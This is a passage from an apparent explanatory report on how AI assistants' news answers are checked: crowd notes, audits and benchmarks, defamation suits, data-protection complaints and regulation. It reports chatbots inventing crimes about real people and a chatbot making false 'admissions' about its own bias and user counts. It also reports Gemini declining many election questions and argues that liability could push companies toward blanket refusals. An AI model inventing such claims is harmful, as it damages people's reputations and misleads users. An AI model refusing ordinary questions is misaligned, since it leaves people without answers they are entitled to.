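| Note B | 70% find it helpful | 70% find it helpful | 70% | 0.45 |

Note A wins the plain vote, but the algorithm attributes its support to viewpoint. For A, *m* + *h* is halfway between 1 and 0, or 0.5, so *h* is 0.25. For B it is 0.7, so only B appears. These rules address the worry about a central arbiter quite well, since neither X nor a majority can force a note to appear, although X still writes the rules.

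The drawback is low coverage. Wack and Warren looked for notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and X was displaying one on 3.3%. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post was accurate, but such notes can't be displayed, so many of the posts could never have had a displayed note. Grok rated about 9,260 of the posts false. Even if all 968 displayed notes were on those posts, they would cover about a tenth of them.

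Notes are also slow. In half of the cases, contributors began writing only after a user had asked Grok, and raters then had to reach agreement. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, reports a median of about six hours to a verdict on a note. Grok's median reply takes less than a minute. Renault and colleagues documented a drop in the use of Community Notes that coincided with Grok's arrival on X in 2025. Many users seem to prefer a quick answer from a machine to a slower one from a crowd, though other changes at X may have contributed to the drop.

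### AI note writers

X has tried to speed up crowd checking by letting AI write some Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes while only people rate them. X admitted AI contributors in September 2025, and by January 2026 they were writing about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful, up from 11% in December, according to Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a later Indicator headline that eight bots were writing half of all notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X added in February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

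AI notes seem to make better use of raters' limited time. The R Street Institute found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each success, compared with 908 for human notes. Both took about equally long to get a verdict. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and most often complained that a note was unnecessary.

People still make the final decision under this arrangement, but they have more to read, and a draft can do harm before they decide. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly disputed a video of a "No Kings" protest against Trump. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the claim, then later deleted his post.

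### Answers that only one person sees

Community Notes works because everyone sees the same post. An assistant's answer usually goes to one person, so nobody else can dispute it. This makes low rates of checking more serious than they were for newspapers. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of checking a claim. If 1,000 people read it in a newspaper, the chance that none of them checks is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If one person reads it in a chat, the chance that nobody checks is 99%.

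Grok's public replies on X are a partial solution, though most reach few people. An AI company could also publish its assistant's answers to the most common news questions and let people of differing views rate them, as they rate Community Notes. This would not cover unusual questions, and companies could not publish private conversations without consent, but mistakes do the most damage on questions that thousands of people ask.

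Users can also check the assistant as a whole, as they did when they got Grok to reveal its instruction about Musk and Trump. How well this works for ordinary errors depends on whether the assistant makes the same mistake with everyone. He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so one user who caught a wrong verdict could have reported it for everyone. Grok's contradictory answers about the destroyed airport were harder to deal with, because after one user reported a wrong answer, the next might have received the right one.

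## The view that outside auditors, regulators and courts should hold AI companies to account

A user who gets a wrong answer from an AI assistant can't tell whether a thousand other people got the same one. The company could find out from its own records, but it has little reason to publish what it finds. Supporters of outside oversight want independent auditors to test the answers, and courts and regulators to act when false answers cause harm.

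The case for outside oversight applies even to honest AI companies. Firms that sell shares to the public have to let outsiders audit their accounts, even if their bookkeepers are honest. An honest AI company can still write a test that favors its product, because its staff will tend to ask the questions they had in mind when they built it. Competition doesn't solve the problem either, because a false answer often harms someone other than the person who asked. If an AI summary falsely tells a builder's customers that he is a fraudster, he gains nothing by switching to another chatbot.

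Some people in the industry accept this argument. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that few people now dispute the need for outside auditors who can examine AI companies' systems, and that the companies' own staff could not do the job.

Outsiders with no legal power can sometimes get AI companies to fix their tools. Politicians had shared apparently real pictures that Google's SynthID Detector, a tool for spotting AI-made images, described as "made or edited" with AI. After Full Fact investigated, Google changed the tool, which now labels those pictures "Unsure".

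### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact's Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark is an attempt to do this kind of checking routinely. For ten weeks in 2026, its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. In the first phase they hand-scored the answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

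They used five criteria. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of how an assistant might fail each one on the earlier question about tap water after a flood.

| Criterion | What the scorers look for | A failure on the tap-water question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | Accurate claims, no inventions, a fair account of the evidence | The answer cites a laboratory test that never happened |
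| Transparency | Stated uncertainty and limits, good sources, fact kept apart from opinion | The answer calls the water safe without naming the water company as the source |
| Timeliness | Current information, and awareness that knowledge may be stale | The answer repeats a boil notice that ended yesterday |
| Consistency | The same answer over time and across different wordings | The water is safe in one answer and unsafe in the next, with no news in between |
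| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, no spreading of misinformation | The answer passes on a rumour that the council hid the results |

The results were mixed but better than the 39 errors in Full Fact's earlier trial might suggest. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic ones. They made more ordinary mistakes, such as presenting outdated information as current or missing that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while many adults in England pay for them.

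Full Fact also found that the chatbots varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

Mistakes like these are hard for a user to catch. Someone who has heard a wild rumour may be suspicious enough to check it, but an out-of-date benefit rate looks just like a correct one. Fact-checkers are also unlikely to look into these mistakes, because nobody is spreading them.

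### What an audit can and can't show

Asking the same questions every day is the best feature of the design. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in twenty, at random, a single test would miss the fault 95% of the time, but 70 daily tests would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.95^70).

The benchmark has only 22 questions, though. If a chatbot always got 20 of them right (91%), and the questions were a random sample of everything people ask, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%. Running the test for another ten weeks would not narrow that range, because it would add answers but no new topics. The sample also isn't random, since Full Fact picked questions that matter to British public life. So the benchmark is good evidence of what kinds of error occur, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

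The report includes the questions and Full Fact's own benchmark answers, so a critic can dispute the scoring. Full Fact also promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full. But once the questions are public, a company could improve its answers to those 22 questions and nothing else. School examiners deal with this by setting new papers and releasing the old ones. A benchmark could do the same, though its results would be somewhat less comparable between years.

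Auditors may also be testing a different version of a chatbot from the one the public uses. OpenAI and Google criticised the earlier trial for this, but Full Fact had used developer interfaces because it could not tell which version people were getting in the apps. A company can therefore withhold the information auditors need to test what the public uses, then criticise them for not doing so. This is probably the best argument for giving auditors a legal right of access.

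Full Fact is only one charity, and an audit is more convincing when others can repeat it. The Open Data Institute has released its own open benchmark of questions about British public services. Elena Simperl, the institute's director of research, said current systems were highly inconsistent. An auditor that depended on AI companies for its income would be in the same weak position as the fact-checkers who depended on Meta.

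### Whose words they are

Auditors can embarrass an AI company but can't make it pay damages. A court can order damages, but it must first decide whether an AI's answer counts as the company's own words or someone else's.

A newspaper is generally liable for what it prints, even when it is repeating someone else. A search engine that links to other pages usually isn't liable for what those pages say. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, such as Facebook users' posts. An AI answer falls between the newspaper and the search engine, because other people supplied much of the material but the company's system wrote the sentence.

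Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. This fits the wording of the law well, because a false accusation that appears on no web page can't have come from another provider. It is less clear what should happen when an AI answer copies a false sentence word for word from a web page.

A Munich court took a similar view of AI Overviews in 2026. Two publishing companies, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, found that searching for their names with the word "scam" produced a summary saying they were known for dubious business practices. The summary had confused them with other firms. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Google did not correct the information after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter.

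A German court rejected Google's argument that the content of its AI Overviews was not its own, and treated the summaries as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). It ordered the company to stop showing the disputed statements or pay a fine. By mid-June Google was contesting the ruling (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*). If the ruling stands, the same reasoning could apply to any system that writes answers from search results.

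The publishers had an easier task than most American plaintiffs because they wanted the statements removed, and a German court can order that without finding that Google was careless. The Americans mostly want damages, and they have to prove fault to get them.

### The American defamation suits

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts nine defamation claims over AI output in American courts by June 2026. The table gives the main ones and the latest step in each.

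| Case | What the AI told people | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Merged a man with a similarly named convict | Court ordered arbitration, 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the 2021 Capitol riot | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | A solar company had faced a state lawsuit | Google lost its bid to leave state court, January 2026 |
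| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving life for murder | Part allowed to proceed, September 2026; amended complaint, October |
| Grybniak v. Google; Grybniak v. X | A court had found a businessman responsible for fraud | Both filed by June 2026 |

*Walters* is the only one of these American cases decided on the merits. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl quickly worked out that this was false and never published it. The Georgia judge held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage. The judge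 gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Google has tried a similar defence in Illinois. According to the legal news service Mealey's (2026), it told a federal judge in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given their disclaimers. That argument is hard to reconcile with the product's purpose, which is to answer questions. Volokh's reply to the general argument, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), is that the law already treats rumour and gossip as capable of doing damage, although people know they are unreliable.

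Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says that its customers did believe the summary. Its sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that former customers told the company they had backed out after reading in Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If it can prove both the belief and the losses, its case will differ from *Walters* on the two points that hurt Walters most.

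Public figures in the United States also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard makes newspapers hard to sue, but a court can at least examine what their reporters and editors knew. The standard is harder to apply to a language model, so plaintiffs look instead at what the company's staff knew.

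The activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over false statements its AI made, argues that he had warned the company. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge had to accept his account as true at that stage (Adams, 2026). By that account, he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to its lawyers on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August 14 to October 17, 2025, and Google does not contend that they are true. But the judge had not seen the letters, so she could not tell which falsehoods, if any, they identified. This matters because a company that knows about one false claim doesn't necessarily know that its model will invent a different one.

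Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's output about itself, which he says included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory of malice, which uses a chatbot's output as evidence against its maker. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he had accused of constantly getting things wrong. That is a fair reply, since a chatbot normally has no access to usage records and the number is very likely also made up. The judge thought it too early to rule the theory out, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

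Her decision means less than it may seem. At this stage, Delaware courts require a plaintiff to show only that success is possible, a lower bar than in federal court. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that it can. The more important consequence is discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Google may have to produce its records of who saw what, which no outside auditor has been able to get.

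The Keene and Grybniak suits involve errors closer to those of ordinary news work. James Keene helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer, and Google's summaries appear to have confused the two men. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one summary described Keene as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although he says the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the kind. The American securities regulator had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud, but the court found only that he had failed to register an offering. Google's AI and Grok both presented the regulator's allegation to users as a court ruling against him for deception, the kind of mistake that newspapers often get sued for.

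Starbuck, Keene, Grybniak and the Munich publishers all say they told the company about the error and the false statements continued. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold companies to account for harms like these. But nobody could sue an AI company over an outdated benefit rate, just as nobody could sue a newspaper over one.

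### Data-protection complaints

People can also complain under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A complainant does not have to hire a lawyer, prove a loss or show that anybody believed the inaccurate statement.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the GDPR's accuracy rule. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Noyb said OpenAI had told him it could not correct the date. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The false story included his real home town and the correct number of children.

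The GDPR is well suited to cases where an AI system falsely says that someone committed a crime, but it only covers information about people, so false claims about vaccines or elections fall outside it. There is also a dispute about whether the model itself stores the inaccurate data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, though its answers can contain it. On that view, a company would have to correct what its assistant tells people, but not necessarily the model.

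### Rules for the gateway

Regulators can also act before anyone complains. The table shows the main European and British measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully in force since February 2024 | The largest search engines must assess and reduce risks to public debate |
| European Media Freedom Act | Most rules in force since August 2025 | Protects media outlets on very large platforms, not in assistants' answers |
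| UK publisher requirement for Google | Imposed June 2026 | Lets publishers opt out of AI features; requires clearer attribution |
| UK fair-ranking requirement for Google | Imposed June 2026 | Requires objective ranking of ordinary results |
| UK user-choice requirement for Google | Still a proposal in late October | None yet |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to treating AI answers as a gateway to information. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each year they must assess the risks they pose to elections, civic debate and public health, and take steps to reduce those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It designated Google Search in 2023, and in 2024 it asked Google and Microsoft how they were handling false information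 from their AI features. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, which made it an obvious candidate for designation.

The Act also requires a yearly independent audit of whether the company has met its legal duties, but the company picks and pays the auditor. Such an audit can find Google's risk procedures in order without anyone testing the chatbot's answers. Full Fact tests the answers but doesn't see the procedures. The two kinds of check would be more useful together, and the Act already lets approved researchers request data from designated companies.

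The European Media Freedom Act gives media outlets only limited protection. A very large platform must warn a recognised outlet, and give it 24 hours to respond, before restricting its content for breaking the platform's own rules. To qualify, the outlet must declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated material without human review. The rule does not apply to search engines, and leaving an outlet out of an AI assistant's answers does not count as suspending it.

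In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special status that lets the regulator set rules for the company's search business, including AI Overviews and AI Mode but not, at that point, the Gemini assistant. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI features without losing their place in ordinary results, which should end the use of the same settings for both. The order also requires clearer attribution of publishers' content, according to *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026). Google will make the opt-out controls available worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

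The fair ranking requirement followed two weeks later and also obliges Google to share data with third-party services, according to Saran's (2026) *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*. The CMA was still analysing responses on the third measure, which concerns user choice, when it last updated *Google's general search services* (2026) on October 26.

These competition rules are meant to stop Google from abusing its size. They could make answers worse if reliable publishers opt out and less careful sites don't. None of the measures in the table requires an AI answer about the news to be true.

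### Refusals and official truth

In 2024 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a legal duty on the makers of language models to reduce what they call "careless speech", meaning plausible answers that contain errors, omissions or bias without any intent to deceive. There are two serious objections to such a duty.

One objection to a legal duty of accuracy is that companies would respond by refusing to answer. Suppose an answer about a named person earns a company one cent, and one such answer in a million leads to a claim that costs $50,000. The expected cost is five cents an answer, so the cheapest policy is to refuse all such questions, including those about a politician's real conviction. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots with 100 questions in the two weeks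 before Britain's general election in July 2024. ChatGPT generally answered, but Google's Gemini often declined to. Google had chosen this policy without a legal duty of accuracy. A voter who gets no answer may go to a worse source.

Making companies liable only after they receive a complaint would reduce the problem, since they could answer freely until somebody objected. It would also fit the facts of most of the lawsuits. But people complain about true statements too, and a company that can't easily check a complaint will be tempted to remove whatever a rich or litigious person dislikes. The public will never know what was removed. A better rule would protect an answer that accurately reports who made an allegation and where, much as American and British law already protects fair reports of court proceedings. Grybniak would still have a case under that rule, because the answers misreported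 the court.

The other objection, and a reasonable one, is that a government that can punish false answers gets a say in what is true. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because, he said, their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated this as possible deception of consumers, though such a ranking is an opinion. China's 2023 rules on generative AI tell companies both to improve the accuracy of their output and to uphold "core socialist values". American courts would probably strike down a broad ban on false answers, as the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in 2012. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) lists the First Amendment among the open questions even in defamation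 suits.

British broadcasting shows that a democracy can legally require accuracy without keeping an official list of truths. The regulator Ofcom requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy", where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. It considers complaints after broadcast rather than approving stories in advance, and looks at how much care the broadcaster took. A similar duty for AI companies could require them to test their assistants, let auditors in and act on errors, while leaving others to judge whether each answer is true. Such a duty would still depend on the regulator's independence, and ministers choose Ofcom's chair.

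### Press councils as a model

Newspapers dealt with the same worry by regulating themselves. Most large British publishers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which they set up in 2014 after a public inquiry into press misconduct. Members agree to follow a code whose first clause requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information. IPSO can order a paper to print a correction and decide where it appears. Unlike a defamation court, it can take up a complaint about a significant error that harmed nobody's reputation, such as a wrong figure for hospital waiting times.

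Critics say that IPSO is too close to the publishers who pay for it. Its power to fine them up to £1 million has had little deterrent effect, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* never joined. AI companies could expect the same criticism if they paid for their own body, as Meta does with its Oversight Board. Still, such a body would be better than having nowhere to complain about a false answer on vaccines.

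Much of what a complaints body for AI assistants would need already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models, and the EBU's toolkit could supply the parts on news. Getting evidence would be difficult. IPSO can look at the article, which is the same for every reader. A body for assistants would have to rely on a screenshot or ask the company for its record of the conversation, then ask the assistant the same question many times to find out whether the error recurs.

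## How accurate assistants are, and compared with what

People who want newsrooms to do the verifying and people who would leave it to the assistant both cite accuracy tests. On August 28, 2026, Full Fact published the 39 major errors it had collected from chatbots. Two days later, NPR reported that chatbots had mostly rejected foreign propaganda and had done better than search engines. Both reports can be right because they measured different things. Full Fact collected mistakes, many of them about pictures, that models made both before and after it had published a check. NPR counted how often chatbots accepted a fixed set of false stories that NewsGuard had already investigated.

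Other published figures are even further apart, with assistants making errors in 3% of answers in one study and 45% in another. Most of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their questions and what they compared the answers with.

### The broadcasters' test

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC produced with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

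The journalists rated each answer under each heading as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
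| Under any heading | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Facts | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Quotations, where there were any | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

The EBU's own figure for accuracy is 20%, because it combines facts and quotations.

Gemini did far worse than the other assistants on sourcing and slightly better than any of them on facts. It produced 57% of all the answers with significant sourcing problems, and without it the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind would drop from 45% to about 34%. In 54% of its answers, the journalists found phrases such as "according to RTVE" with no link, or with a link to some other outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects this may have happened because Gemini was asked to use a particular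 broadcaster's sources and complied only by naming the broadcaster. Few ordinary users make such a request, so Gemini's 72% rate of significant sourcing problems may be higher than in everyday use. But 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page, which would make them harder to check.

Many of the factual errors came from out-of-date information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told testers that he was still pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Some errors came from faulty reasoning. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one.

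The results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% on whether Trump was starting a trade war and 40% on "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which would be a hard question for a reporter too. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall rate by ten percentage points.

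The test was easy in some ways. The organisers picked questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, and picked them well in advance, so few of the stories were still breaking. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. But the graders worked for organisations that compete with assistants for the public's attention. Hiding the assistants' names guarded against favouritism among the four companies, but a journalist could still be hard on all of them.

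### Two rounds at the BBC

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in that round to 37% of 237 in the second. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, mainly because Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. With samples of this size, a six-point fall could be chance, but a fourteen-point fall probably isn't. The first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the products may have improved by more than these figures show.

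These answers are now a year and a half old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 as the default by the time the study came out. The EBU (2025) said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). So the 45% is good evidence about free assistants in mid-2025 but not about their current error rate.

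### Questions built on propaganda

NPR's test is more recent and included search engines as a comparison group. It used 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected results for the same questions from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

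Huo explains that NPR checked whether each chatbot answer began accurately or by challenging the false premise, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. About three-quarters of the answers were debunks. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports 12 complete failures among the 180 answers, which leaves roughly 30 muddled ones. In one muddled answer, Meta AI credited *Le Point* with a story the magazine never ran, then raised doubts six paragraphs later.

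A page of search results failed if the only relevant links on it repeated the false story uncritically. Of 120 pages, 18 failed, or 15%, compared with 7% for the chatbots. The rule was lenient on the search engines, since a page with nine false links and one sound one would pass, though a reader could still click on a false one. The comparison was also lenient on the chatbots, because it left out their muddled answers.

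The total for search engines includes Yandex, which had to deal with Russian propaganda among other things. If 12 of the 18 failed pages came from Yandex, the other three engines failed on 6 pages out of 90, the same rate as the chatbots. The test also used only 15 stories, so one difficult story could account for several failures. I therefore read the result as showing that a chatbot was at least as safe as a search for this kind of question, but not that it was safer than Google.

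The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links, but quality differed a lot among the three companies. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed to debunk most of the stories, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing had failed, and Bing no longer shows a summary for them.

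Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is fair for muddled answers, which can still help a careful reader, but those answers don't affect the comparison with search engines. The second is true, so these results can't show how often assistants mislead people in general. But rare questions are the right ones for this test, because propaganda does best on questions that few reliable sources have covered.

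### NewsGuard's own monitor

Chatbots did much worse in NewsGuard's regular monitor than in the test NewsGuard ran with NPR. For the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard analysts put 10 false claims from the news to 11 chatbots in January, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. The 11 included all six from the NPR test and smaller services such as Pi and You.com. The rate of complete failure in the NPR test was 7%, and the four models that Wack and colleagues tested repeated fabrications 3% of the time.

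Much of the difference arises because NewsGuard deliberately tries to make the chatbots fail. In earlier editions, it asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in the voice of someone who wanted to spread it. A chatbot that writes a propagandist's article on request is a real problem, but the person who asked for it has not been misled. A figure that combines such requests with sincere questions is a poor guide to how often ordinary readers are misled.

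NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The EBU notes that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. If all their other answers debunked the false claims, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots gave more right answers and more wrong ones because they had stopped declining to answer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

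NewsGuard repeated the test in May 2026 with the same 11 chatbots. It releases the full results only to people who fill in a form, which makes them harder for outsiders to examine. It also sells ratings and lists of false claims, which is another reason to look closely at its methods, though NPR's more favourable test relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks too.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

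The tests so far compare an answer with what journalists or fact-checkers judge to be true. Grounding studies compare it only with the pages it cites, which is much easier on a large scale. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 of Google's AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and look for each claim in the text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

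| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cited page supports it, at least broadly | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

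The last three rows make up the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. An average summary contained 13 claims, and 58% of the summaries had at least one unsupported claim.

Some of the 11% of claims counted as unsupported reflects how the researchers checked them. When someone asks about the weather, Google takes the temperature from a live feed and cites a weather page. The researchers read that page hours or days later, when the number had changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather forecasts, counted as supported. School closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale. The researchers also did not read pages on social and video platforms, which account for about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.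 That assumption is very charitable, so the true figure for these summaries is probably somewhere between the two. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches run in the background.

An unsupported claim can still be true, because the model may have learned it in training or read it on a page it did not cite. The claim about Coachella tickets may well be right, but the reader can't confirm it from the links. An error is much more likely when a cited page contradicts the claim, as with Artemis II, whose flight plan was to loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Even then, the page itself is sometimes wrong or out of date. So the 11% is not an error rate, though the 2.7% is closer to one. A person who reads only the summary has no way of noticing the errors in that 2.7%.

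### Medical answers

Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported claims most often in health, at 94.8%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower figure for Google's health answers six months later.

In September 2026, researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. Google showed a summary for 96.4% of them. A program called HallOumi checked the statements that had a readable source attached and judged that the source supported 47.1% of them. HallOumi was stricter than the human checkers, so the researchers corrected for this and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a range of 45% to 69%. Of all the statements in the summaries, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One summary advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the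 cited pages recommended.

The two studies looked at the same product and the same subject but found support rates of 95% and 57%. Their questions were very different, since Xu and colleagues used short trending searches and HealthBench contains detailed questions from imagined patients. The unit also matters, because Xu and colleagues judged single facts, while HallOumi judged whole statements, which may contain several. If each fact independently has an 89% chance of being supported, a statement that combines three of them has a 70% chance (0.89³). Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the summary cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to the particular statement.

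The measuring tool is probably not the whole explanation. Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, used the same program on a different set of questions for the *New York Times* and found 67% of statements supported.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against the physicians' lists. Summaries with well-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than summaries with badly supported ones. Summaries that cited nothing scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Gemini, the model behind the summaries, may write most of an answer from its training and then find pages that seem to support it, though the researchers could not test this. That explanation would fit the EBU's results, in which Gemini was the worst of four assistants on sourcing and the best on facts. A reader who checks the links may learn very little about whether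 the answer is accurate or complete.

The measured accuracy of these summaries depended on the check used. On a general check for factually incorrect information, 93.4% passed. On the 2,065 questions for which physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. These included 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check. The summaries lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, and HealthBench's questions are longer than typical searches, so the low scores partly reflect the brevity of the format. In emergencies, the summaries told people to seek care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

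### The missing newsroom

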